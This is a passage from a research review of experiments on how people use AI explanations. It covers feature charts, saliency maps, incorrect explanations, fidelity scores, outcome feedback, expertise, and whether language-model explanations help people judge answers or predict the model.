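For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation gave enough information to judge only one of them. With the bar chart, for example, one statement was that raising a person's body mass index and insulin would raise their predicted risk. The right answer was "cannot infer", because the bars show how much the model depends on each feature but not whether higher values raise or lower the predicted risk.

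| Explanation | Correct on the statement it settled |
|---|---|
| Decision surface | 85% |
| Feature importance | 68% |
| Counterfactual | 53% |
| The model itself | 50% |

People did much worse on statements that the explanations did not give enough information to judge. They did best with counterfactuals, but even then only 39% recognized that they could not infer the answer, barely more than the third expected from guessing. "Cannot infer" was the right answer to four of the eight statements, but participants chose it less than twice on average. With the bar chart and the model itself, participants who wrongly thought they could infer the answer were also more confident than those who realized they couldn't.

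Xuan and colleagues' data only partly support their conclusion that the explanations people understand most easily are also the ones they over-interpret most. People over-interpreted the bar chart and the decision surface more than the counterfactual, but not reliably more than the model itself, which they found hard to understand. The statements used to measure over-interpretation also differed between explanations, so some may have been more tempting. The data better support the finding that people rarely notice what an explanation leaves out, even when everything in it is true. A label on the chart, such as "these bars do not show whether a feature raises or lowers the risk", could help, but the experiment didn't test one.

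### False reasons for correct answers

An AI system can also give a correct answer with a false explanation. In August 2024, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues asked 160 people to classify photographs of buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian (*Don't Be Fooled*, 2025). Three groups of 40 got advice from the language model GPT-4o, and the researchers used only cases where the advice was correct. One of these groups also got a correct explanation, and another got an explanation that described features of the wrong style. Afterward, everyone classified six more buildings without help and described each style in their own words. ChatGPT scored the descriptions, and its scores agreed well with those of two human raters.

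| | No AI | Advice only | Advice, correct explanation | Advice, incorrect explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with the AI available | 60.8% | 87.9% | 92.5% | 86.0% |
| Accuracy afterward, without help | 51.3% | 65.4% | 72.5% | 63.3% |
| Score for describing the styles | 57.2% | 62.4% | 60.0% | 54.6% |

Participants could have scored perfectly by copying the AI. Those given incorrect explanations rejected good advice significantly more often than those given correct ones. But they did about as well as people who saw no explanation, so incorrect explanations mostly removed the benefit of having an explanation.

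People who had read false reasons also described the styles less well than people who had seen only the answers. This is the clearest sign that they learned flawed reasoning, although their scores were not reliably lower than those of people who had read correct explanations or had no AI.

The paper's abstract goes further and says that incorrect explanations impaired people's ability to do the task alone. The results for the later buildings do not establish this. The gap between 63.3% and 72.5% was not statistically significant, and people with incorrect explanations did nearly as well as those who saw only advice. They had also improved by about 11 points since an initial test, probably because seeing twelve correctly labeled buildings taught them something about the styles, even with incorrect explanations.

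### Reasons that fit a wrong answer

The advice about buildings was always right, so the experiment couldn't show how people respond to a wrong answer with a good explanation. *Imperfections of XAI* (Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) tested that case by asking 136 people, 83 of them experts, to identify birds. Each person named the species in a photograph, saw the AI's answer with an explanation, and then answered again. The AI was right about six of the twelve birds. Its explanations were correct for three of the birds it got right and three of the birds it got wrong, and incorrect for the rest.

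Some participants saw a text about the bird, and others saw three similar photographs. The researchers counted the photographs as correct if they all showed the species the AI had named, even when the AI had named the wrong one. Experts who had first identified the bird correctly and then saw wrong advice kept their answer 57% of the time with incorrect photographs but only 29% of the time with correct ones. Three matching pictures of the wrong species apparently led many experts to abandon the right answer, and text did not have this effect. Part of the difference may instead be because some of the "incorrect" photographs showed the bird's true species and so supported the expert's answer.

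When the AI was right, non-experts who had first been wrong adopted its correct answer 26 percentage points more often with consistent photographs than with mismatched ones. With text, the difference was 3 points. Over all twelve birds, the correctness of the explanation had no reliable effect on final accuracy. Since the AI was wrong half the time, the help and the harm may have partly canceled out. The researchers tested 18 hypotheses and used a looser significance threshold than usual (p < 0.1), so their smaller effects are tentative.

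The same pattern appeared in a medical setting. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) gave 85 doctors and medical students 80 chest X-rays each. For each X-ray, an AI suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and it was right 70% of the time. Participants saw the suggestion alone, with a saliency map, with a short text, or with both. Three radiologists had rated how much of each explanation was clinically correct. These ratings measure whether an explanation is true of the patient, not whether it is faithful to the model.

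| | AI is right | AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation mostly correct | Convincing: supports a right answer | Misleading: supports a wrong answer |
| Explanation mostly incorrect | Confusing: casts doubt on a right answer | Revealing: helps expose a wrong answer |

In the "convincing" and "revealing" cases, the saliency map and text together made people roughly 4 to 6 points more accurate than they were with the AI's suggestion alone. In the other two types of case, saliency maps lowered accuracy by about 5 points. In one "revealing" case, the AI wrongly suggested atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, and the poor explanations helped clinicians reject the suggestion. Making an explanation more medically accurate would therefore not always help, because it can make the AI's mistakes more believable.

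Text explanations alone caused overreliance. When the AI was wrong, people who saw only text were 6 points less accurate than people who saw a saliency map and 7 points less accurate than people who saw both. When the AI was wrong but the text was mostly correct, they were 10 points more likely to agree with the AI than people who saw no explanation. Participants liked the text best, and they thought the AI with saliency maps was less accurate, although the same AI made all the suggestions. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) found that people who were unsure of a problem were the most likely to accept a wrong AI answer if it came with a short explanation citing sources.

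### Accuracy by degrees

In the experiments on buildings and birds, each explanation was either correct or incorrect. Real post-hoc explanations are usually partly correct, and developers compete to make them slightly more correct. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such differences in degree affect how well people can predict a model's output.

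The researchers invented a task so that they would know the perfect explanation and participants could not rely on common sense. Each case was a randomly generated wavy line of 200 points, with either a peak or a valley 30 points wide added to it. A simulated AI labeled lines with an added peak as class A and lines with an added valley as class B. The random part of the line had peaks and valleys of similar size, so participants needed a heatmap to find the added one. The heatmap showed where to look but not which shape meant which class.

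The researchers varied accuracy by shifting the highlighted region sideways so that it covered 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the true region. Each of the 200 participants saw heatmaps at only one of these levels. They practiced on 20 lines, learning the AI's answer after each, then predicted its answer for 20 more without feedback. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Overlap with the true region | Correct predictions of the AI |
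|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

Participants' accuracy was clearly lower when explanations were 70% or 55% correct than when they were 100% correct. The difference between 100% and 85% was inconclusive, because the data fit both a loss of 15 points and no loss. Accuracy did not differ meaningfully between 70% and 55%, which Baer and colleagues take as a sign of a threshold below which further errors matter little. A simpler reading is that people at 70% were already close to guessing. They had only about 4 points left to lose, so a test for a 10-point drop was almost certain to find none. The experiment does show that a fairly small amount of error can make this kind of explanation nearly useless. At 70%, the heatmap still covered most of the peak or valley, yet no participant predicted more than 75% of the answers.

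Perfect heatmaps did not guarantee understanding either. Of the 51 people who had them, only 23 predicted at least 80% of the AI's answers, and many of the rest did little better than chance. When those 23 described the rule, 12 named the peaks and valleys, nine named a different pattern, and two named none. The last 11 may have learned what to do with the highlighted region without being able to put it into words.

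People also couldn't tell when their heatmaps were poor. Among those whose heatmaps had 55% overlap, 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% of those with perfect heatmaps. People's ratings of their understanding matched their performance only when the heatmaps were fully accurate.

Every group in the experiment saw heatmaps, so the results can't show whether a poor heatmap is worse than none. The experiment also didn't use a real model, and errors in real explanations may look different from a highlighted region shifted sideways.

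### Do fidelity scores predict human performance?

Baer and colleagues could set the accuracy of their explanations because they had made up the rule. For a real black box, researchers have to estimate accuracy with a fidelity score. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes three kinds of score that can give conflicting results for the same explanation. The shop from the first section, with sales of 100·x1·x2, shows how. It is fully open and fully stocked, so its sales are 100, but they would be zero if either feature were zero.

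- Comprehensiveness is how far the output falls when the features ranked highest are removed. Removing either feature takes sales from 100 to 0, so every ranking gets the best possible score.
- Sufficiency is how far the output falls when only the features ranked highest are kept. Keeping just one feature also takes sales to 0, so every ranking gets the worst possible score.
- Completeness is whether the numbers for the features add up to the change in the output, which is 100. SHAP's 50 and 50 pass, and the slopes of 100 and 100 fail. An explanation that gave opening hours 100 and stock 0 would also pass, although stock matters just as much.

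These scores can therefore rank explanations differently, as *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes in a general framework. A wrong explanation can also easily score well on some of them. Mumuni and Mumuni cite Fake-CAM, a deliberately wrong saliency map that outscored leading methods on existing measures. Judging explanations by eye doesn't solve the problem either, since *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) found in tests on image classifiers that how plausible an explanation looks doesn't show how faithful it is to the model.

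Several studies have tested whether explanations with higher fidelity scores help people more. Baer and colleagues summarize three, all on images. Nguyen and colleagues (2021) found no relationship between fidelity scores and how well people classified images with an AI's help. Colin and colleagues (2022) found no clear link between the scores and people's ability to predict a model's behavior, and on some datasets people did worse with the higher-scoring explanations. Kares and colleagues compared three kinds of saliency map and found that the best one depended on whether they were judged by fidelity scores, people's performance or people's opinions. These studies could have missed a real benefit of fidelity, because they compared whole methods, whose maps also differ in detail and appearance, and because people can often recognize the object in a picture without help.

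The 2026 heatmap experiment removed both problems and found an effect, but only for large losses of accuracy. It is still unknown whether the smaller differences that usually separate competing methods matter to people. A low fidelity score is a good reason to reject an explanation, if the score measures what it should. A high score is weak evidence that people will do better, because the rules that misled the law students matched the model in 97% to 98% of cases. Fidelity also does not measure whether the model is right. A developer choosing between two methods with similar scores would learn more by testing both with the people who will use them, including some cases where the model is wrong.

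## When does a person with an explained model beat the model alone?

People who see a model's predictions usually make better decisions than people who work alone, but they often do worse than the model, as in the apartment-price and hotel-review experiments.

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) combined the results of 74 studies that measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) summarize the results and reanalyze the data in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. It tended to beat both when people alone were better than the AI, and to fall short when the AI was better. Neither explanations nor the AI's stated confidence was enough to make the combination better than both people alone and the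 AI alone.

Almost three quarters of the factory workers with heatmaps beat their model, and so did people who priced houses in Ames with a model that left out some of the features.

### Why an accurate model is hard to beat

A person who sees a yes-or-no prediction can change the result in two ways, by correcting a wrong prediction or by spoiling a right one. To beat the model, they have to correct more predictions than they spoil. Suppose the model is right in a share p of cases, and the person corrects a share w of its wrong predictions and spoils a share s of its right ones. The person's accuracy is then

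p × (1 − s) + (1 − p) × w

and it exceeds p only if w is greater than s × p / (1 − p). The table shows what this means for someone who spoils just 5% of the model's right predictions.

| Model's accuracy | Share of the model's errors the person must correct to match it |
|---|---|
| 60% | 7.5% |
| 80% | 20% |
| 90% | 45% |
| 95% | 95% |

An explanation that only persuades people to follow the model lowers both s and w. If people are less accurate than the model, this can bring them closer to its accuracy but not above it, because someone who always agrees with the model is right exactly as often as the model. To beat the model, people have to tell its good predictions from its bad ones. They have slightly more opportunity to beat it when estimating quantities such as prices, because a person whose errors run in the opposite direction from the model's can gain by choosing a number in between.

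### Errors that people can recognize

People are more likely to correct a model whose errors conflict with common sense. Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, deliberately trained such a model, a generalized additive model that predicted hourly bike rentals. They gave it only a small part of the available data, which raised its average error from about 80 bikes to about 130. Some of its curves became implausible, including one in which demand rose in high winds.

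The 42 participants all had jobs that involved making decisions, and they spent an average of 74 minutes on the experiment. They knew the model was imperfect and could see its curves. They first practiced on 16 cases, learning the true number of rentals after each one. The model predicted half of these cases well and half badly. During practice, some participants could ask a chatbot about the curves, while others had a page of written questions and answers. Everyone then predicted rentals for similar new cases without feedback or assistance, and more accurate predictions earned a larger bonus.

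Participants' predictions were off by 99 bikes on average, compared with 121 for the model. When asked to pick the range of a feature in which the model was most mistaken, they were right 33% of the time, while guessing would be right 17% of the time. The chatbot made no detectable difference. Its users were off by 101 bikes, compared with 98 for people with the written help, and the two groups scored about the same on questions about the model.

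These results show that people can beat a weak model, but not that explanations helped them do it. Everyone saw the curves and got feedback during practice, so there was no comparison group that went without either. A participant who knows that few people cycle in a gale could have corrected the model without looking at a curve. Kruschel and colleagues raise this possibility and plan a larger experiment that varies the curves, the assistance and the feedback separately.

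The model's weakness may explain most of the result. In the earlier bike experiment by Bohlen and colleagues, people who could freely adjust a good model's predictions missed by 97 to 103 bikes, compared with 80 for the model alone. Participants here did about as well with a much poorer model, which was enough to beat it. The cases differed, so the comparison is rough. The researchers had also chosen half of the cases because the model was bad at them, so participants had far more errors to correct than they would in normal use.

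### Information that only one side has

A person may also know something that the model leaves out, as in Ames, or a model may use information that people can't interpret. In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) measure these gaps in information with complementary value, from the framework of Hullman and colleagues. Complementary value is how much an ideal decision-maker who already knew people's own answers could still gain from extra information, such as a model's prediction.

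Guo and colleagues turned this measure into an explanation. They used guesses collected earlier to estimate what people would guess without the model's prediction. Their version of SHAP calculates how much each feature contributes to the value that the prediction adds beyond that guess, and the screen highlights the features that contribute the most.

They tested it with 421 people, who each priced 12 houses in Ames, first alone and then with a model. The screen showed six features, but two of them, the year of remodeling and a rating of the materials, appeared only as "Feature X" and "Feature Y" on altered scales. One model used all six features, and the other used only the four that people could understand. The researchers added noise to the six-feature model's data so that the two models were about equally accurate. The table shows how much people's average error, as a percentage of the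 sale price, fell from their first estimate to their final one.

| What participants saw | Six-feature model | Four-feature model |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 5.96 points | 6.33 points |
| Prediction and SHAP | 5.88 points | 6.22 points |
| Prediction, SHAP and highlights | 6.94 points | 5.31 points |

The highlights helped by about one percentage point with the six-feature model and hurt by about as much with the four-feature model. The six-feature model's extra information came from features that people couldn't read, and highlighting where that information lay seems to have helped them recognize when to defer. With the four-feature model, the highlights could only mark features people could already judge, such as the living area. Ordinary SHAP made no difference with either model.

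The researchers analyzed each person's 12 estimates as if they came from 12 different people, so the differences are less certain than they look. They also measured improvement against people's own first guesses, so the experiment doesn't show whether anyone beat the model. Because the missing information was on the model's side, this kind of highlight could at most help people decide when to follow the model.

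Guo and colleagues also reanalyzed a 2022 experiment in which 5,524 people judged whether videos were deepfakes. An ideal decision-maker who knew only the model's predictions could have captured about 65% of the value of all the available information. People's judgments contained about 15% before they saw the predictions and about 30% afterward. Their final answers therefore left out more than half of the useful information in the predictions. People also used one visible clue, a flickering face, less than the model did, so an explanation that pointed it out might have helped.

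A person working with a model is most likely to beat both the person alone and the model alone when each has information the other lacks. Guo and colleagues studied the detection of heart problems from chest X-rays and found that radiologists' reports added information to the predictions of five models, and that each model added information to the reports. But no one in that analysis worked with a model, so it shows only what a good combination could gain.

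### Feedback on outcomes

People might learn when to overrule a model if they find out the right answer after each case, but Berger and colleagues found that participants learned the right answers as they went along in only 10 of the 74 studies. In the typical study, participants judged 30 cases in one session, without practice or feedback.

Berger and colleagues compared results with and without such feedback. They measured the difference in performance between the person and model together and the better of the two alone, in standard deviations, so a positive number means the pair beat both.

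| | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All results | −0.17 | +0.12 |
| Results with AI explanations | −0.31 | +0.30 |

Explanations without feedback were associated with clearly negative results (95% credible interval −0.48 to −0.11). With feedback, the estimate was positive but uncertain (−0.18 to 0.48) because it rests on only 24 of the 370 results. Without explanations, feedback made no detectable difference. Berger and colleagues suggest that explanations help mainly when people can learn from feedback how reliable the AI is.

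None of the 74 studies assigned feedback at random, so the studies that gave feedback may have differed in other ways, such as by using tasks that are easier to learn. The pattern held when the researchers controlled for other study characteristics one at a time, but they say only an experiment can settle the question.

Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues ran an experiment with 800 people on Mechanical Turk and 711 on Prolific, a similar marketplace. They described it in *Will We Trust What We Don't Understand?* (2021), which was published in 2024 as *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*. Participants estimated how likely couples from a speed-dating event were to want a second date, based on details such as their ages and their ratings of each other. They judged ten couples alone and then again with a black box's predictions. Some saw a global explanation made with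 SHAP, some saw a local one made with LIME, and some saw neither. Half of the groups also learned what each couple had decided. The table shows how much people's error fell once they had the model's predictions.

| Explanation | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.6% | 18.5% |
| Global | 17.0% | 22.1% |
| Local | 15.8% | 21.4% |

Feedback made people follow the model more closely in both experiments, but it reliably improved accuracy only among the Mechanical Turk workers. Explanations did not reliably improve accuracy in either experiment, and feedback did not make them more useful. That conflicts with the pattern across the 74 studies. Perhaps people could learn little from ten couples about when the model goes wrong, especially since second dates are hard to predict. Ahn and colleagues also compared people with their own first guesses, not with the model, so the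 two analyses measure different things.

Feedback also had a drawback. When following the model had made someone's answer worse, they relied on it less for the next couple, and their error on that couple tended to be larger. The model was better than people on average, so people who relied on it less after one bad experience were discounting good advice.

### When good advice looks wrong

Feedback can also mislead people when luck decides most outcomes. In a 2022 experiment, Altintas, Seidmann and colleagues asked people to choose daily bread orders for an imaginary store (*The Effect of Interpretable Artificial Intelligence on Repeated Managerial Decision-Making under Uncertainty*). In one version, daily demand was equally likely to be anything between 50 and 950 loaves. Even a sensible order of 500 would miss demand by 225 loaves on average, so the best policy looks wrong on most days.

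An algorithm that learned from past sales recommended an order each day for 30 days, after participants had chosen their own. By the end, its recommendations were about 3% away from the best possible order. Participants could keep their own number or adopt the algorithm's. Only 52 of the 609 people in the analysis earned more than the algorithm would have, and always following it would have raised profits by about 10% on average. How often people adopted its recommendations depended on what they knew about it:

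| What participants saw | Recommendations adopted |
|---|---|
| General information only | 45% |
| Why the algorithm works as it does | 47% |
| How it calculates an order, step by step | 40% |
| Both explanations | 36% |
| Its total profit so far, beside their own | 48% |

People who saw both explanations adopted significantly fewer recommendations than people with only general information. The drop for those who saw just the calculation was borderline significant. Altintas and colleagues think the cause was "computational overconfidence", meaning that people who could follow the calculation came to believe they could do better themselves. Their evidence is participants' written comments, because they did not measure participants' confidence in their own calculations. The longer explanations may also have put people off for other reasons.

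Altintas and colleagues cite a field experiment that supports the same conclusion. DeStefano and colleagues (2022) studied a retailer that was replacing a simple moving average with a neural network for restocking. Staff used the neural network's recommendations more than the moving average's, although they could understand only the moving average.

In the bread store, people with unpredictable demand adopted more recommendations at first but lost interest faster than people with steady demand. Altintas and colleagues suspect that people with unpredictable demand judged the algorithm by how well it matched each day's demand, though it was designed to earn the most over time. Showing people the algorithm's total profit raised their trust but did not reliably raise adoption above that of the group given general information.

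### Expertise

Noticing a model's error also takes some knowledge of the subject. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a preprint of an article that *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026, compared people with different levels of knowledge. In one experiment, 623 people without medical training each judged whether 12 photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was right about ten of them. Everyone saw its prediction and confidence, and some also saw a heatmap, similar photographs or a written explanation from GPT-4V, a language model that can read images. The table shows the change in people's accuracy, in percentage points, after they saw the AI's answer.

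| What participants saw | AI right | AI wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With a heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With a written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Each display that helped more when the AI was right also did more harm when it was wrong. The written explanation did better overall because the AI was right five times in six, though the differences between displays across all photographs were not significant. If the effects stayed the same with a weaker AI, the written explanation would do worse than the bare prediction once the AI's accuracy fell below about 58%. Overall, people's accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%, but they would have reached 83.3% by copying the AI.

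In a second experiment, 153 primary care physicians had the harder task of naming the skin disease in each photograph, with help from an AI that was right about 79% of the time. Working alone, they got the disease right with their first choice in 11.5% of cases, and the AI's help raised this by about 21 percentage points. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe) reports that, in the published version of the study, the physicians did best with only the prediction. In the preprint, the prediction alone added about 26 points and the written explanation about 18, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

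Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians resist the AI's mistakes, because its wrong answers barely changed their accuracy. But the physicians were right only about one time in nine, so their accuracy could hardly fall. A physician who switched from one wrong diagnosis to the AI's wrong diagnosis would have looked unaffected. A comparison with 320 medical students who did the same task is better evidence that expertise matters, since the students followed the AI more often than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong. The physicians' first choices also remained far less accurate than the AI's predictions, so resisting its errors was not enough to beat it.

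*Comparing Explanatory and Exploratory Explainable User Interfaces for AI-Supported Clinical Decision-Making* (Fredriksdotter, Kuratomi Hernandez and Quintero, 2026) examines expertise among healthcare workers. Between April and June 2025, 17 clinicians judged patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, using two interfaces. One showed a fixed summary of the most important features with text interpreting them. The other let clinicians question the model interactively. Each clinician saw three patients with each interface, and the AI was wrong about one of the three.

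The clinicians' accuracy was 72.5% with the summary and 74.5% with the interactive version, a difference of one decision out of 51. Both figures are above the AI's 67%, but the AI was wrong about every third patient, which left plenty of room for improvement. Clinicians with intensive care experience rejected the AI's wrong recommendation 86% of the time with either interface. Among the less experienced, this fell from 50% with the summary to 20% with the interactive version. Judging by the percentages, there were only ten less experienced clinicians, so the fall comes from three people. The interactive version also took more time and effort, and clinicians were more confident with it but not more accurate.

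Experience may protect people less when the task has no clear right answer. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* (August 2026) is a technology firm's summary of research from Harvard, MIT and the University of Washington. It describes an experiment in which 228 experienced evaluators screened nearly 50 entries to an innovation contest. When a language model recommended passing or rejecting an entry without explaining why, the evaluators' decisions moved closer to those of four experts. Adding a written rationale removed that benefit, mainly because evaluators rejected more entries that the experts would have kept. The summary gives no error rates, so the size of the effect is unclear. The experts' opinion was the only standard, and it may not predict which entries would have succeeded.

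### Deciding before or after seeing the prediction

People who decide before seeing the model's prediction have their own opinion to weigh against it. In the apartment-price experiments, the harm from visible coefficients disappeared when people estimated first, but other parts of the procedure had changed too. Xu and colleagues tested the order directly. Half of their participants gave a diagnosis and then saw the AI's answer. The other half saw the AI's answer from the start and later reconsidered their diagnosis with that answer hidden.

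The order made no difference to final accuracy for the public or the physicians, but it may have affected how people handled the AI's errors. Xu and colleagues call people deferential if they were never right about a case that the AI got wrong. Seeing the AI first raised the share of deferential people among the public by about 8 percentage points, though this was not significant after adjusting for other differences between participants. Among physicians with written explanations, the share rose by 19 points.

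The label is rough because a person who ignores the AI but doesn't know the disease also counts as deferential. A physician who was right 11.5% of the time and saw two wrong predictions would be labeled deferential 78% of the time even if they ignored both. According to the preprint's abstract, showing the AI first led to worse outcomes when the AI was wrong, but these results don't support so firm a conclusion. Asking people for their own opinion first lowers accuracy only slightly, but the experiment doesn't show that it is enough to make them better than the model.

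## Do the findings hold for large language models?

Most of the models discussed so far make one kind of prediction from a fixed set of features. A large language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, takes in text and produces text, and it has billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Nobody can read an explanation from these numbers. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) observes that they are a perfectly faithful account of the model but don't help anyone predict what it will do.

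Users usually get an explanation that the model writes itself, either as reasoning before the answer (a chain of thought) or as a justification after it. Researchers can also use tools that inspect the model's internal activity.

A written explanation often has a different purpose from a LIME or SHAP chart. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) treats written explanations as supporting details for why an answer is correct, and does not assume that they describe how the model reached it. An explanation can help people judge whether an answer is right without describing the model's actual process, as long as they can check the reasons, but it must describe that process accurately to help them predict what the model will do next.

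### Explanations, sources and wrong answers

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 80 people each judged whether 20 claims were true or false. The claims came from a game in which players try to fool one another with facts from Wikipedia. Each group of 16 people had different help. ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, judged 78% of the claims correctly. The table shows people's accuracy separately for the claims ChatGPT got right and those it got wrong.

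| What participants saw | ChatGPT right | ChatGPT wrong | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% | – |
| Ten Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% | 2.5 |
| ChatGPT's answer and explanation | 87% | 35% | 1.0 |
| ChatGPT's arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% | – |
| Paragraphs and ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 43% | 2.7 |

Overall, people were right 74% of the time with the explanation and 73% with the paragraphs, but the explanation saved them a minute and a half per claim. When ChatGPT was wrong, people with its explanation did worse than people with no help. Arguments for both sides removed that harm but also much of the benefit, since readers no longer had a single answer to adopt. People given both the explanation and the paragraphs took the longest and did not do reliably better than people given only one.

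When people who saw only an explanation rejected a wrong one, the most common reason, in about 41% of cases, was that the text contradicted itself. Kim and colleagues followed up on this in a larger experiment in August 2024. In it, 308 participants each answered eight hard questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, with answers from a fictional AI called Theta. Theta was wrong half the time. Its answers came with an explanation, three links to sources, both or neither, and each person saw every combination. The table shows how often people answered correctly.

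| What came with the answer | Theta right | Theta wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Explanations made people agree with Theta more often, whether it was right or wrong. Sources raised agreement with right answers by less than explanations did, and lowered agreement with wrong ones. People could not tell good explanations from bad, and rated the justification 5.5 out of 7 in both cases. When a wrong answer came with an explanation, the share of people who would have asked a follow-up question fell from 65% to 28%.

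Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction. In the one about Brazil, the answer was "yes", but the explanation put the country's population at 213 million out of 430 million. People agreed with wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation was contradictory and 83% of the time when it was consistent. Some of this gap may come from differences between the questions, since only three had contradictory explanations.

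Sources probably helped partly because some people read them. Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked a link. When Theta was wrong and had given sources, people who clicked were right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who didn't, though the difference may be because careful people click more. The researchers found the linked pages mostly accurate and relevant, which the links from real chatbots often are not.

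The two experiments give similar estimates of how accurate a model must be for its explanations to help. Based on the figures above, people do better on average with an explanation than with Wikipedia paragraphs if the model is right more than about 70% of the time, and better than with sources if it is right more than about 75% of the time. Today's models are more accurate than that on many everyday questions. The remaining errors would be rarer, but people would be more likely to accept them.

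Newer explanation formats have the same weakness. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* tested reasoning traces, summaries of those traces and justifications written afterward on people who could not check the solution. The reasoning traces and the justifications made people accept the model's answers more often, whether or not they were correct. Only a "dual explanation", which seems close to the two-sided arguments that Si and colleagues tried, helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

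### Where explanations helped

Explanations did much better in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), which used questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test.

| What participants saw | Correct overall | Agreed when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Prediction and probabilities | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
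| Prediction and expert's explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Prediction and language model's explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

Judging by these figures, the AI was right about 60% of the time, so people who saw the language model's explanations beat it by about 12 points. They also corrected far more of its errors than people who saw only the prediction. This may be because an LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it. Readers can check each step of an argument against the passage, but they cannot check a claim about Neptune's moons just by reading it. That would fit the idea, from the section on explanation methods, that explanations help to the extent that they let people verify a prediction. The experiment did not vary how easily people could check the reasoning, so this remains a guess.

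In *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), expert trivia players working with AI systems also beat those systems alone. In two tournaments, 23 players formed teams and chose AI teammates from 16 systems built on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On the questions that teams answered together, the players first agreed on a guess, then saw guesses from two AI systems, each with a confidence score and an explanation, and gave a final answer. The players' first guesses were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%. Always picking the better of the two AI systems for each question, which nobody could do in advance, would have scored 77.6%.

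Explanations seem to have played a small part in this. An experienced player who coded the recordings found that teams cited agreement between the AI systems in 54.8% of their decisions and explanations in 4.4%. When an explanation pointed to specific clues in the question, teams abandoned wrong answers 12% more often. But the best predictors of a correct answer, such as coherent reasoning, differed from the predictors of which explanation teams would trust, such as quotation marks and wording close to the question's. Every team saw explanations, so the tournaments cannot show how the players would have done without them.

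### Can people predict a language model from its explanations?

In 2023, Chen and colleagues adapted simulation tests to text and called the result counterfactual simulatability. In one of their examples, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people in Morocco rarely eat pork. A reader would expect it to say that pork belly is also hard to find there, but GPT-4 answered that it is not.

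For each explanation, language models wrote up to ten related questions. Workers on Mechanical Turk then inferred the answer that the explanation implied, or marked the question as one it did not settle. The measure is

precision = related questions where the model gave the expected answer / related questions that the explanation settled

If people use an explanation to predict a model's answers to six questions and five of the predictions are right, the explanation's precision is 83%. On yes-or-no questions, GPT-4's explanations had a precision of 81% when it reasoned before answering and 84% when it justified the answer afterward. The precision of GPT-3.5's explanations was about 77% either way. How convincing people found an explanation had almost no relation to its precision (a correlation of about 0.02). Training models to write explanations that people like may therefore not make the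 models easier to predict.

Chen and colleagues had no group that made predictions without the explanation. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) added that comparison. The 28 participants predicted GPT-4's answers to variations on yes-or-no questions, with and without GPT-4's explanation of its original answer. With the explanation, accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, about 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance. Confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Accuracy was lower than in the 2023 work partly because people had to predict every answer, including those that the explanation did not settle.

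The participants' comments help explain why the gain was small. The explanation helped when it stated a rule that also covered the new question, but not when the new question changed a condition the explanation didn't mention. Sometimes a convincing detail led people away from a correct guess. One person read that mail carriers have a safer job than some others and concluded that the model would call police work dangerous.

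How much explanations help also depends on the task. When the output is a longer text, people can't predict its exact words, but an explanation can still help them narrow down what it will contain. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) found that explanations helped people predict news summaries but helped much less with medical suggestions.

### Language models as stand-ins for people

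Because experiments with people are slow and expensive, researchers increasingly use language models in place of human readers. When Hong and Roth tested both, explanations raised people's accuracy by 2 percentage points, a weaker language model's by about 30, and a stronger one's by about 15. On the same questions, the language model's predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time, when coin flips would match half. Chen and colleagues had found that GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another. But their readers only had to judge what an explanation implied, which is a narrower task than predicting what a model will do.

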